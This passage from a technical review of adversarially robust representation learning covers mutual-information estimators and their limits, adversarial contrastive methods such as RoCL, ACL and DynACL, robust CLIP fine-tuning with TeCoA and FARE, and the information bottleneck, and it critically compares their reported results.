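Zhu and colleagues also measured representation vulnerability, the information an attack can remove, in VGG, ResNet and DenseNet classifiers and in Hjelm and colleagues' small network. Some versions were trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, and others adversarially, with a budget of 2/255 or 8/255. Networks with lower vulnerability generally had smaller gaps between clean and robust accuracy.

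This correlation is weak evidence that reducing vulnerability makes a network robust. The networks differ mainly in how much adversarial training they had, which could lower both quantities without one causing the other. The two measurements would also be closely related anyway, because the representation here is the vector of class scores, and an attack must change those scores to change the predicted label. Comparing networks with the same adversarial training but different vulnerability would be more informative. The experiments with unsupervised encoders are better evidence because they change the objective directly.

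The measurements also show how far the theoretical cap on robust accuracy lies above the accuracy of real networks. For the adversarially trained networks, the cap was about 75% and observed accuracy about 50%. For the ordinary networks, worst-case information and robust accuracy were both near zero, but the cap was still about 30%. Zhu and colleagues call the bound reasonably tight. Part of the gap comes from their use of a simple form of Fano's inequality. The sharper form would lower the cap to about 70% for the adversarially trained networks and 10% for the ordinary ones. The remaining 20 points for the adversarially trained networks may be there because a better classifier is possible on the same scores or because the theorem is loose, and this comparison can't show which.

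In the small network, they also measured 128 individual features in the second convolutional layer. These features were less vulnerable in the adversarially trained version, so the difference between the two kinds of training appears well before the class scores. A layer's information is at most the sum of its features' information, so a single attack that leaves every feature with little information also leaves the whole layer with little. But measuring each feature under its own worst attack doesn't show that such an attack exists, because the attack that removes information from one feature may leave the others intact.

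Saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the loss, were also less noisy for the robust encoders and followed the outlines of objects more closely. These maps are easier to interpret, but saliency maps do not measure how far an attacker can move the features.

### When the attack fools the estimator

An attack can lower $J$ without removing any information. In the horse-and-deer example, suppose small changes to the images always reverse $z$, so that horses produce "deer" and deer produce "horse", while the estimator's image branch still recognises the animals. Every matched pair now disagrees and scores 0. Half of the mismatched pairs still agree, so the estimate falls from 0.57 to $0-1.43=-1.43$ nats. The true mutual information is still 0.693 nats because a new estimator could reverse its scores, as with the inverted coin feature.

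An attacker this strong could also remove the information completely by making every image produce "horse", since there are only two possible outputs. When the features are more complex, an attack may be able to confuse a particular estimator but not to erase the information the features contain.

The order of the optimisation matters here. By definition, the attacker moves first, and the best possible estimator for the moved images then measures how much information remains. In the algorithm, PGD attacks an estimator whose weights are fixed. In general,

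$$\max_\theta\min_{X'}J(X',\theta)\;\le\;\min_{X'}\max_\theta J(X',\theta)\;\le\;I_\epsilon(g),$$

where $J$ is now the value with unlimited data and $I_\epsilon(g)$ is the true worst-case information. Even with a perfect attack and unlimited data, the algorithm can therefore underestimate the worst-case information. An imperfect attack can push the error the other way.

An estimator that gives every pair the same score gets $J=0$ whatever the attack does. A result near zero, like those for the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, could therefore mean either that the attack removed the information or that it could defeat every useful scoring rule the estimator learned.

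However, this flaw may help with training. The encoder does well only if one fixed scoring network can still match each attacked image with its own representation. A downstream classifier's weights are also fixed when the attack comes, so it needs features with similar stability. Worst-case mutual information does not require this stability, since it allows a different decoder for each attack. This may be one reason the method found partly robust features.

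### How much information a sample can prove

Estimating mutual information is hard even without an attacker. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes $N$ samples and returns a number that is, with 99% probability, no higher than the true mutual information, whatever the distribution. They prove that for $N\ge50$ such a method will, with at least 96% probability, return no more than

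$$2\ln N+5 .$$

With 10,000 samples, at most 23.4 nats of mutual information can be certified. Certifying 100 nats would take about $4\times10^{20}$ samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) describes the same problem, in which the required sample size grows exponentially with the mutual information.

The problem with MINE's formula comes from the exponential in its second term. Suppose the network scores every matched pair in a batch at 20 and all 128 mismatched pairs at 0, so the formula gives 20 nats. Even if one in 128 mismatched pairs would normally score 20, a sample of 128 has a 37% chance of containing none. Including such pairs at their true frequency raises the second term to about $20-\ln128$, which reduces the estimate to $\ln128=4.85$ nats. McAllester and Stratos show that a reliable bound of this type must allow for such unseen pairs, and so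 cannot exceed $\ln N$ for a sample of size $N$.

They also found an error in the original MINE paper, which had claimed that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially. Its proof applied Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sample averages, as though the formula averaged the score itself, but the formula averages the exponential of the score. The remaining result, which Zhu and colleagues rely on, is that the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows without limit, but this gives no guarantee for any particular number of images.

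Whether MINE's estimate is too high or too low depends on the sample size. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) explains that MINE gives a lower bound in the limit of large samples, because a network can represent only some of the possible scoring rules. A more flexible network reduces this shortfall but increases the error from limited data. Small batches push the estimate upwards, because the formula subtracts the logarithm of a batch average, which is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true average. Zhu and colleagues measure the final value on separate test images to limit overfitting, but they still average over batches.

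The estimates for trained networks are at most 1.75 nats, well below even the 4.85-nat ceiling for 128 samples, so these limits don't explain why they are so low. The limits matter more for the copying problem, because an encoder that copied its input could carry thousands of nats, and no estimator with a realistic number of images could reliably distinguish that from a few dozen nats. Training therefore probably gives the encoder little reward for storing as much as it can, which may be another reason it didn't copy the image.

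McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating mutual information as a difference between two entropies, each from a cross-entropy loss. The result is neither a guaranteed upper bound nor a guaranteed lower bound, but it gave better estimates than existing lower bounds in their synthetic tests. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) uses a related method to track the information that features contain about the label $Y$:

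$$I(Z;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Z)\approx H(Y)-\text{cross-entropy of the predictions}.$$

This leaves out information about the image that is unrelated to the label. It is also much smaller, at most 0.693 nats for two equally common classes such as real and generated images. But it requires labels, and an attack can distort the estimate too. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 10% on every attacked image, the cross-entropy is 2.303 nats and the estimate is $-1.61$ nats. True mutual information is never negative, so this estimate reflects the classifier's errors more than the information left in the features.

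### Later methods

Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2024) extend this approach to privacy in *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory*. They reuse the worst-case MINE term, adapt the 2020 code, and also train the encoder to hide a private attribute, such as a person's gender. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the task was to detect grey hair under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1. With the privacy term switched off, their method's robust accuracy was 87%, compared with 89% for TRADES. Adding task labels to the encoder's training raised their result to 91%. The robustness part took 60% of the training time.

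Zhang and colleagues conclude that defences based on robust representations outperform adversarial training, and they cite the 2020 paper as earlier evidence. But that paper reports the opposite on CIFAR-10, with 31.5% for the representation method and 40.5% for supervised adversarial training. The new evidence is weak. The version without labels did worse than TRADES, and the two-point lead of the version with labels comes from one comparison with no reported spread. Zhang and colleagues do not state how many of the faces have grey hair, so it is unclear how much better 87% is than always answering "no". The main test was ten-step PGD with steps as large as the whole perturbation budget, and the Carlini–Wagner attack lowered accuracy further, to 85%.

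The results on the Adult Income dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, are harder to reconcile with useful features. Without the privacy term, clean accuracy was 68% and robust accuracy 63% in one experiment, and 71% and 56% in another. Unless Zhang and colleagues rebalanced the data, always predicting the lower income would have scored about 76%, with or without an attack, because about that share of people in the original dataset are in the lower income group. Their robustness theorem is uninformative here because it covers tasks with two classes, for which its lower bound on adversarial risk is never above zero.

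The privacy results illustrate a weakness of objectives without labels. Distinctions that survive an attack stay in the representation whether or not the task needs them. With only the robustness and utility terms active, a classifier could infer gender from the CelebA features with 81% accuracy. Increasing the weight on privacy reduced this to 62%, but robust accuracy fell from 87% to 79%.

Researchers have also developed robust encoders for graphs, which consist of nodes and the links between them. *Unsupervised Adversarially Robust Representation Learning on Graphs* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) trains one without labels and relaxes the optimisation problem to reduce computation. It reports an average improvement of 16.5% over existing methods under attack across node classification, link prediction and community detection.

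Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Enhanced Robustness in Unsupervised Graph Representation Learning*, argue that applying information maximisation to attacked graphs may rest on a biased assumption. In the formula for images, for example, the moved input $X'$ contains the attacker's perturbation, so maximising $I(X';g(X'))$ can reward an encoder for recording the perturbation along with the original picture. They propose keeping the information in the clean graph and removing whatever the attack added.

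*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation* (2022) similarly treats an attacked image as a mixture of a natural pattern and an adversarial one, and separates the information that the network's output carries about each. It trains its estimator on natural images, so the estimates for attacked images depend on how well the estimator generalises to inputs unlike its training data.

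*Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) uses mutual information to make the training attacks more thorough. An ordinary attack can stop once changing a few features alters the prediction, which leaves other weak features untouched. In this method, the attack therefore also reduces the mutual information between the clean and attacked representations, so that it disturbs as many weak features as possible. Adversarial training on the attacked images should then break the link between those features and the labels.

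## What does contrastive learning with attacked inputs achieve?

Contrastive learning trains an encoder on unlabelled images by making it match two altered versions of the same picture. Its usual loss, InfoNCE, is a metric loss with many negatives, and it also gives a lower bound on mutual information. Training on clean images alone gives no protection against attacks. None of the seven label-free encoders in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* kept more than 0.03% accuracy under one PGD attack on CIFAR-10. The best contrastive encoders trained with attacked images roughly match plain supervised adversarial training of the same small network, with far fewer labels.

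### One loss, two readings

SimCLR, a widely used form of contrastive learning, makes two random views of each image by cropping it, flipping it and changing its colours. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the two views of image $i$ in a batch of $K$ images, and let $s_{ij}$ be a score for how similar the representations of $x_i$ and $y_j$ are. In its basic form, the loss is

$$L=-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_{ij}}}.$$

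This is the cross-entropy for identifying which of $K$ candidate views comes from the same picture as $x_i$. SimCLR's score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, divided by a constant $\tau$ called the temperature.

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{s_{ii}}$ gives

$$L=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{s_{ij}-s_{ii}}\Big).$$

Each exponent in the InfoNCE loss compares a negative with the positive, as a triplet loss does. With a single negative, the loss is $\log(1+e^u)$, where $u$ is the negative's score minus the positive's. It equals 3.05 when $u=3$ and 0.05 when $u=-3$, close to the 3 and 0 that $\max\{0,u\}$ gives. So InfoNCE is a smoothed triplet loss that uses the whole batch as negatives. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, point out that InfoNCE with a dot product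 as the score matches an existing metric loss, the multi-class K-pair loss.

The loss also gives hard negatives more weight, without a separate search for them. At a temperature of 0.5, a negative with a cosine similarity of 0.9 gets about five times the weight of one with a similarity of 0.1. At a temperature of 0.1, the ratio is about 3,000, which is close to TLA's practice of using only the nearest negative.

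The link to mutual information comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which introduced the loss. If the images in a batch are independent, then on average

$$\log K-L\;\le\;I(X;Y),$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the two views. The original derivation used an approximation, but *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) gives an exact one. If the views had nothing in common, no encoder could do better than guess, so $L$ would be at least $\log K$ and the bound at most zero.

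Since $L$ can't be negative, the bound can't exceed $\log K$, which is 6.24 nats for 512 candidates. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 0.69 nats, and showing that two views share 20 nats would take about 485 million candidates. SimCLR's score lowers the limit further because, at a temperature of 0.5, two scores can differ by at most 4. With 512 candidates, this limits the bound to about 3.9 nats, however good the encoder is. Two views of a photograph probably share much more information than that.

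### Does the information or the metric explain the success?

An encoder that copies its input keeps all the information that two views share, so the copying problem from worst-case mutual information also applies here. To test how much this information matters, Tschannen and colleagues cut MNIST digits in half and trained encoders to match the top half of each digit with its bottom half. A linear classifier then predicted the digit from the features of the top half alone. On raw pixels, it reached about 85% accuracy, and small supervised networks reached about 94%.

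The first experiments used encoders that are invertible by design. Such an encoder loses no information, so the true mutual information is at its maximum whatever the weights are, and training can't raise it. Yet the InfoNCE estimate and the classifier's accuracy both rose during training. Another experiment trained an invertible encoder to make the digits as hard as possible for a linear classifier. The classifier then did much worse than it did on raw pixels, although the encoder had kept all the information.

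Another experiment allowed the encoder to discard information. At the start of training, the encoder's output was close to a copy of its input. Both halves of each digit contained the same random noise, which an encoder has to preserve to maximise the mutual information. Training made the encoder steadily harder to invert, which suggests that it was suppressing the noise. Training therefore moved the encoder away from maximum mutual information, even though the objective was supposed to increase it.

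The two readings of contrastive learning, as information estimation and as metric learning, differ most clearly on the choice of score function. A flexible score is better for estimating information because it can only tighten the bound, while metric learning benefits from a simple score, which forces the encoder itself to arrange the images sensibly. Tschannen and colleagues found that using a small neural network as the score gave features barely better than raw pixels. A simple bilinear score, $x^\top W y$, gave the best features, although its bound was the loosest under a second estimator that does distinguish between the scores. When they trained two kinds of encoder to the same estimated information, the convolutional one gave clearly better features, so architecture also mattered.

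These results are evidence against mutual information as the main explanation. Because the experiments used small networks on halves of digit images, the results are weaker evidence for the metric-learning explanation, which Tschannen and colleagues call plausible. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information and correct it with a small change. The corrected version estimates mutual information more accurately, but its features are no better for later tasks, which also suggests that mutual information is not the main explanation.

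### Attacking without labels

An ordinary attack needs the correct label in order to raise the classification loss. In contrastive learning, the attacker can instead raise $L$, by changing a view until it looks less like its partner and more like other images in the batch. The encoder then trains to lower the loss on the attacked views:

$$\min_g\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_i,\,\delta_i'\in S}L\big(\{x_i+\delta_i\},\{y_i+\delta_i'\};\,g\big)\Big].$$

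PGD approximates the inner maximum. Because $\log K-L$ is a lower bound on the mutual information between the attacked views, the attack lowers an estimate of that information, and training raises it again. As in Zhu and colleagues' method, the attack targets a fixed score, and the encoder has to keep attacked images recognisable by that score.

Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, introduced a version called RoCL. It attacks one view of each image and adds the attacked view as another positive, so that training pulls together the clean view, its attacked copy and the other clean view. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder's features of clean images reached 83.7% accuracy without an attack and 40.3% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. With ordinary SimCLR, accuracy was 91.3% and 0.6%.

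Kim and colleagues also tried other losses for the attack and concluded that the contrastive loss works best. But an attack that maximised the squared distance between the two views gave 40.1% robust accuracy and a higher clean accuracy, 88.4%. The negatives therefore seem to matter little when making the attack, though they may matter in the training loss.

They also report that RoCL resists unfamiliar attacks better than supervised adversarial training, with 63.8% accuracy versus 59.3% under an $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.5. That attack was too weak to support the claim. It left an undefended network with 13.0% accuracy, when an effective attack of this size should reduce it to almost zero. Doubling the attack size from 0.25 to 0.5 also lowered RoCL's accuracy by only 2.6 points, although the first 0.25 had lowered it by 17.

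### What later versions changed

RoCL puts clean and attacked views through the same network, which causes a problem in the batch-normalisation layers. These layers rescale features using averages over many images, and clean and attacked images have different averages. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, gave each kind of image its own normalisation parameters and shared all the other weights. Their best version, ACL, sums two contrastive losses, one on a pair of clean views and one on a pair of attacked views.

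ACL's robustness depended heavily on having separate parameters for clean and attacked images. After adversarial fine-tuning, ACL scored 52.8% under PGD with two sets of parameters and 40.1% with one. With the encoder frozen and a classifier trained on clean images, it scored 30.3% under PGD using the parameters for attacked images and 0.2% using those for clean images. The other encoder weights were identical, so a developer who loaded the set for clean images by mistake would lose nearly all the robustness.

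Random crops cause a different problem, because a crop may contain only a patch of an animal's fur, whereas an attacker at test time alters the whole photograph. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents AdvCL, which therefore leaves the two cropped views clean and attacks the full image as a third view. In the paper's ablation, this raised accuracy under PGD from 42.5% to 50.2%. Adding a fourth view with only the image's fine detail raised it by another 0.3 points, too little to interpret.

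AdvCL also prepares the encoder for classification. A separate network, trained without labels on ImageNet, computes features for the images, and a clustering algorithm groups the images by those features. AdvCL then uses the groups as substitute labels (pseudo-labels) in ordinary adversarial training alongside the contrastive loss. Without these pseudo-labels, accuracy under PGD was 1.6 points lower and clean accuracy 3.1 points lower.

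Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, attribute much of the remaining weakness to the strength of the random alterations. Contrastive learning needs strong alterations, because the encoder learns little about content from matching two nearly identical pictures. But they also make the training images unlike the test images. By one measure, the mismatch was six times as large as with the mild alterations used in supervised adversarial training. Strong alterations can also make a robust answer impossible, because images from different classes can give identical views even before an attack. Some CIFAR-10 images, for example, contain areas so dark or bright that crops of them are completely black or white.

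Using a fixed medium strength was a compromise that helped only partly, raising ACL's accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.6% to 41.8%. Luo and colleagues' method, DynACL, reached 45.0%. It starts at full strength and lowers it by a twentieth of the full value every 50 epochs over 1,000 epochs, while shifting weight from the clean loss to the attacked one. DynACL++ extends this by clustering the encoder's own features and using the clusters as labels for another 25 epochs of adversarial training. It reached 46.5%.

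### The methods under one protocol

Luo and colleagues used AutoAttack to evaluate all four methods on a ResNet-18 in three ways. Two freeze the encoder and train only a linear classifier, one on clean images and the other on attacked images. The third uses labels to fine-tune the whole network adversarially, so pre-training provides only the starting point. Each entry gives percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, then under AutoAttack.

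| Pre-training | Frozen, clean classifier training | Frozen, attacked classifier training | Whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial | 84.35 / 46.23 | 83.22 / 47.00 | 80.23 / 48.96 |
| RoCL | 77.90 / 26.12 | 75.62 / 29.69 | 78.51 / 45.02 |
| ACL | 79.32 / 37.62 | 76.57 / 40.91 | 82.11 / 49.46 |
| AdvCL, ImageNet pseudo-labels | 80.85 / 42.57 | 79.41 / 42.54 | 83.27 / 49.97 |
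| AdvCL, CIFAR-10 pseudo-labels | 73.23 / 37.46 | 73.15 / 37.28 | 82.31 / 48.58 |
| DynACL | 77.41 / 45.04 | 72.87 / 45.72 | 81.84 / 50.54 |
| DynACL++ | 79.81 / 46.46 | 78.84 / 47.95 | 81.94 / 50.31 |

With a frozen encoder and a classifier trained on clean images, DynACL++ is about as robust as supervised adversarial training. Its lead of 0.2 points is smaller than the sampling error of about half a point, though Luo and colleagues present it as the first time that a method without labels has beaten its supervised counterpart. DynACL++ is also 4.5 points less accurate on clean images. The comparison isn't quite even, since the final stage of DynACL++ uses TRADES, while the supervised network had plain adversarial training. DynACL++ is still much more robust than RoCL.

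Fine-tuning the whole network shrinks the gap between the best and worst method from 20 points to 5.5, and leaves DynACL only 1.6 points ahead of a network that began with supervised adversarial training. The benefit may be smaller in larger networks. Jiang and colleagues found that, compared with a random start, ACL pre-training raised accuracy under PGD by 3.5 points for a ResNet-18 but only 1.3 points for a WideResNet-34-10.

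The early PGD scores were much too high for some methods. In Fan and colleagues' own tests of frozen encoders, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the score of supervised adversarial training by 2.2 points and that of ACL by 3.7. AdvCL's score fell by 7.9 points and RoCL's by 11.2, to 28.4%. AdvCL's lead over ACL shrank from 7.6 points to 3.4. The large drops for AdvCL and RoCL suggest that these methods partly obstruct PGD's cross-entropy attack as well as making the network more robust.

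AdvCL's remaining lead may depend on ImageNet. When Luo and colleagues replaced the ImageNet network with one trained on CIFAR-10, AdvCL did no better than ACL. Fan and colleagues had tried a similar replacement and lost almost nothing. Without an attack, their version reached 80.3% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for Luo and colleagues' version. The two recipes appear similar, so the lower figure may reflect a poor training run.

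### Few labels

Tests with few labels give the best reason to use contrastive methods. Jiang and colleagues pre-train an encoder on all the images, fine-tune it on the few labelled ones, use the result to label the rest, and then train adversarially on everything. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels (500 images), 86.7% of the generated labels were correct, compared with 37.7% without pre-training.

Luo and colleagues tested the resulting networks with AutoAttack. With 500 labels, ACL reached 45.7% accuracy under attack and DynACL++ reached 47.0%. This is about the same as supervised adversarial training, which reached 46.2% with all 50,000 labels, 100 times as many. Clean accuracy was 7 to 10 points lower than with supervised adversarial training, and the training recipes differ.

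Contrastive learning has a similar advantage on STL-10, which has far more unlabelled images than labelled ones. With a frozen encoder, DynACL++ scored 70.9% on clean images and 47.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 49.4% and 29.2% for supervised adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, where every training image has a label, the supervised network was ahead by nearly 7 points on clean images and 3 under AutoAttack.

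### False negatives and cost

Without labels, the loss treats every other image in the batch as a negative. In a batch of 512 CIFAR-10 images, about 51 of the negatives for a photograph of a horse are other horses. Training pushes them all away, although the later classifier needs them close together. Attacks make this worse, because the easiest way to raise the loss may be to make the horse resemble another horse. That change wouldn't harm a classifier, but the encoder is still trained to resist it.

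*Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) tries to correct for such false negatives and reports consistent gains for both RoCL and ACL, averaged over five runs. *Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training* (2023) describes other remedies, such as choosing positives and negatives by their predicted class. Positives can also cause problems, because if an attack has made a view look like a different image, pulling the clean view towards it may move the clean view in the wrong direction. Some methods therefore treat the clean and attacked views in a pair differently.

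Selecting negatives by class also weakens the link with mutual information. Tschannen and colleagues prove that when the samples in a batch depend on each other, InfoNCE is in general neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information. If leaving the other horses out of the negatives improves the features, the improvement is much easier to explain by distances than by the bound.

The other main obstacle is the amount of computation required. For each image, SimCLR needs two forward and backward passes per training step. ACL needs 14 (five to attack each of two views and four for the update), and it trains for 1,000 epochs. On one consumer graphics card, ACL took 32.7 hours, AdvCL 105.0 and DynACL++ 30.3. DynACL does benefit from long training, since its robustness was still rising after 2,000 epochs, whereas that of supervised adversarial training peaked near epoch 100 and then fell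 12 points. Researchers have tried to shorten training by using only an informative subset of the images. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) instead attacks each crop separately in EMP-SSL, a method that combines many crops of each image into one representation.

### Robust image-text encoders

CLIP, which Radford and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies contrastive learning to pictures and their captions. An image encoder and a text encoder learn to give matching pairs similar vectors. CLIP can then classify images without further training (zero-shot classification). It encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a horse" for each class and picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the image's. Many other systems reuse its image encoder, including chatbots that accept pictures.

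Training CLIP again from the beginning with attacks would be extremely expensive, so most defences fine-tune the existing image encoder. Chengzhi Mao, who led the work on TLA, and other colleagues proposed TeCoA in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022). It keeps the text encoder fixed. If $u_c$ is the vector for the name of class $c$, the loss for an image of class $y$ is

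$$\max_{\delta\in S}\;-\log\frac{e^{\cos(g(x+\delta),\,u_y)/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{\cos(g(x+\delta),\,u_c)/\tau}}.$$

This is InfoNCE with class names as the candidates. It avoids false negatives because each class appears only once, but it needs labelled images, usually from ImageNet.

FARE, from Schlarmann and colleagues' *Robust CLIP* (2024), needs neither labels nor text. It trains the new encoder $g$ to give an attacked image the same representation that the original encoder $g_0$ gave the clean one:

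$$\max_{\delta\in S}\;\|g(x+\delta)-g_0(x)\|_2^2 .$$

This resembles Panum and colleagues' penalty on how far an attack moves a representation. The fixed target prevents collapse because the original representations differ from one another, so a constant encoder would have a high loss. FARE uses no negatives and does not estimate mutual information, so it relies entirely on CLIP's existing arrangement of the images.

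A short calculation shows when that is enough. Suppose the attack can move the representation at most $r$ away from $g_0(x)$. The lead of class $y$ over class $i$ is $(u_y-u_i)\cdot g_0(x)$ before the attack, and the attack can reduce it by at most $r\|u_y-u_i\|_2$. The label is therefore safe if

$$(u_y-u_i)\cdot g_0(x)>r\,\|u_y-u_i\|_2\quad\text{for every }i\neq y.$$

If the vectors for "horse" and "deer" are 0.6 apart and the lead is 0.09, the attack has to move the representation by at least 0.15 to erase that lead. The same small $r$ protects any set of classes that the original CLIP separates well. However, PGD only estimates $r$, so the protection isn't guaranteed.

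According to *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), fine-tuning with the TeCoA loss makes the encoder much more robust, but the encoder generalises poorly to classification tasks outside its fine-tuning data and harms chatbots that use it. An encoder fine-tuned with the FARE loss can replace the original in such a chatbot with little drop in performance on clean inputs.

Comparisons between these methods depend heavily on the training settings. TeCoA's original recipe used two PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget on CIFAR-10. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) confirms Schlarmann and colleagues' finding that ten steps, a different optimiser and two epochs instead of ten give better results. A comparison with the original recipe therefore makes TeCoA look weaker than it is.

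*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) replaces TeCoA's fixed phrases with varied descriptions generated by another model. The paper compares several methods after fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet, measuring robustness with 100-step PGD at 1/255 and averaging results over 15 other datasets. FARE had the highest clean accuracy, but the best version of the new method beat it by 17.46% in robust accuracy. The ranking is plausible because FARE's loss keeps it close to an encoder with almost no robustness. The size of the gap is less certain because the new method's developers measured it themselves, using only one kind of attack and very small perturbations.

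Other recent methods try to combine the two aims. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR, which both add a penalty to TeCoA for differing from the original CLIP. PMG-AFT penalizes differences in predictions, and TGA-ZSR penalizes differences in the image regions the model attends to. CARE, from *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026), fine-tunes separate copies of the encoder, with TeCoA and FARE as the bases, and aligns their representations during training.

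All these methods protect only the image encoder. An attacker may also change a few characters of the text, and *Robustness in Both Domains* proposes a way to make the text encoder robust too. Other defences leave both encoders unchanged and try to undo an attack on the image at test time. *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports better results with this approach, without fine-tuning. One earlier defence of this type relies on the observation that attacked images are unusually stable under small random noise. An attacker who knows this can look for adversarial examples that lack this stability, so such defences need to be tested against adaptive attacks before their scores can be compared with those of a fine-tuned encoder.

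## Should a robust representation keep more information or less?

Zhu and colleagues train an encoder to keep as much information about the image as it can under attack. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 1999, does nearly the opposite. It keeps information that helps predict the label and discards the rest. Researchers have claimed that each approach makes networks more robust. The two differ only in how they treat detail that isn't needed to predict the label, but robust accuracy depends on whether information about the label survives an attack. Bottlenecks trained on clean images have done badly in stronger tests, and adding one to adversarial training has usually gained about a point or less.

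### Information about the label and detail within classes

Suppose an encoder computes the representation $Z$ from the image $X$ alone, perhaps adding random noise. If $Y$ is the label, then

$$I(X;Z)=I(Y;Z)+I(X;Z\mid Y).$$

The last term is what $Z$ still reveals about the image to someone who already knows its label. The identity follows from splitting the information that $Z$ carries about image and label together in two ways:

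$$I(X;Z)+I(Y;Z\mid X)=I(Y;Z)+I(X;Z\mid Y).$$

The second term on the left is zero, because the label reveals nothing more about $Z$ once the image is known.

With ten equally common classes, $I(Y;Z)$ can't exceed $\log 10=2.30$ nats. Any other information in $Z$ is detail within classes, such as a horse's colour or the direction it faces. A code that gives each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images its own vector carries 9.21 nats, of which 2.30 identify the class and 6.91 identify the image among the 1,000 in that class.

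The bottleneck maximises

$$I(Y;Z)-\beta\,I(X;Z)=(1-\beta)\,I(Y;Z)-\beta\,I(X;Z\mid Y),$$

where $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets the price of keeping information. At $\beta=0.1$, the code for individual images scores $2.30-0.92=1.38$, and a code that contains only the label scores $2.30-0.23=2.07$. The encoder that copies its input, which maximises worst-case mutual information, therefore loses here. Compression to 2.30 nats doesn't conflict with Zhu and colleagues' theorem either, since their cap on robust accuracy disappears at 1.61 nats.

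| Objective | Information about the label | Detail within classes | Inputs in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary information maximisation | raises | raises | clean |
| Worst-case information maximisation | raises | raises | attacked |
| Information bottleneck | raises | lowers | clean |
| Adversarial training | raises | no direct effect | attacked |

### What compression can remove

An attacker can use any pattern in the image that affects the features. If the features don't encode the texture of a horse's coat, changing that texture doesn't help the attacker. This is a reasonable argument for compressing away patterns unrelated to the label. But the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe do predict the label, so they contribute to $I(Y;Z)$ and the bottleneck objective gives no reason to discard them.

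Clean inputs alone aren't enough to tell which patterns are fragile. Suppose the inputs 0, 2, 21 and 23 are equally likely, and the label is whether the number is above 10. One encoder outputs exactly that, and another outputs whether the number is odd. They agree on all four inputs, so every quantity computed from clean data is the same for both, including the bottleneck objective and the ordinary mutual information. Each output carries 0.693 nats about the label and no other information about the input. If an attacker may add or subtract 1, the first encoder keeps all its information, but the second loses all of it because the attacker can make every number even.

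To distinguish the encoders, the loss must include attacked inputs or limit how fast the features change. Adversarial training includes attacked inputs, and its cross-entropy also controls the relevant term, $I(Y;Z')$, where $Z'$ is the representation of an attacked image $X'$. This term is at least $\log 10$ minus the cross-entropy on attacked images, so a cross-entropy of at most 0.5 nats under every allowed attack would guarantee at least 1.80 nats about the label. Worst-case information maximisation also uses attacked inputs, but it rewards the sum $I(Y;Z')+I(X';Z'\mid Y)$, which an encoder can raise by recording more detail within classes.

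### The variational bottleneck

Neither term of the bottleneck objective is easy to compute for images. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both with bounds. Their encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each feature, then draws the feature at random from that bell curve. The loss for one image is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid x)}\big[-\log q(y\mid z)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big).$$

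Here $p(z\mid x)$ is the distribution of features for image $x$, $q$ is the classifier, and $r$ is a fixed normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The KL divergence measures how far $p(z\mid x)$ is from $r$, and its average over images is an upper bound on $I(X;Z)$.

For one feature with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\log\sigma^2)$. A feature with $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=0.1$ has a divergence of 3.81 nats, and one with the same mean and $\sigma=1$ has a divergence of 2, so the penalty favours noisy features. If an attack moves the mean by 0.2, the shift is two standard deviations for the first feature and a fifth of one for the second. Alemi and colleagues similarly suggest that small perturbations have difficulty getting through a noisy bottleneck. However, the encoder can still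 increase the distance an attack moves the mean, and the loss does not measure that distance.

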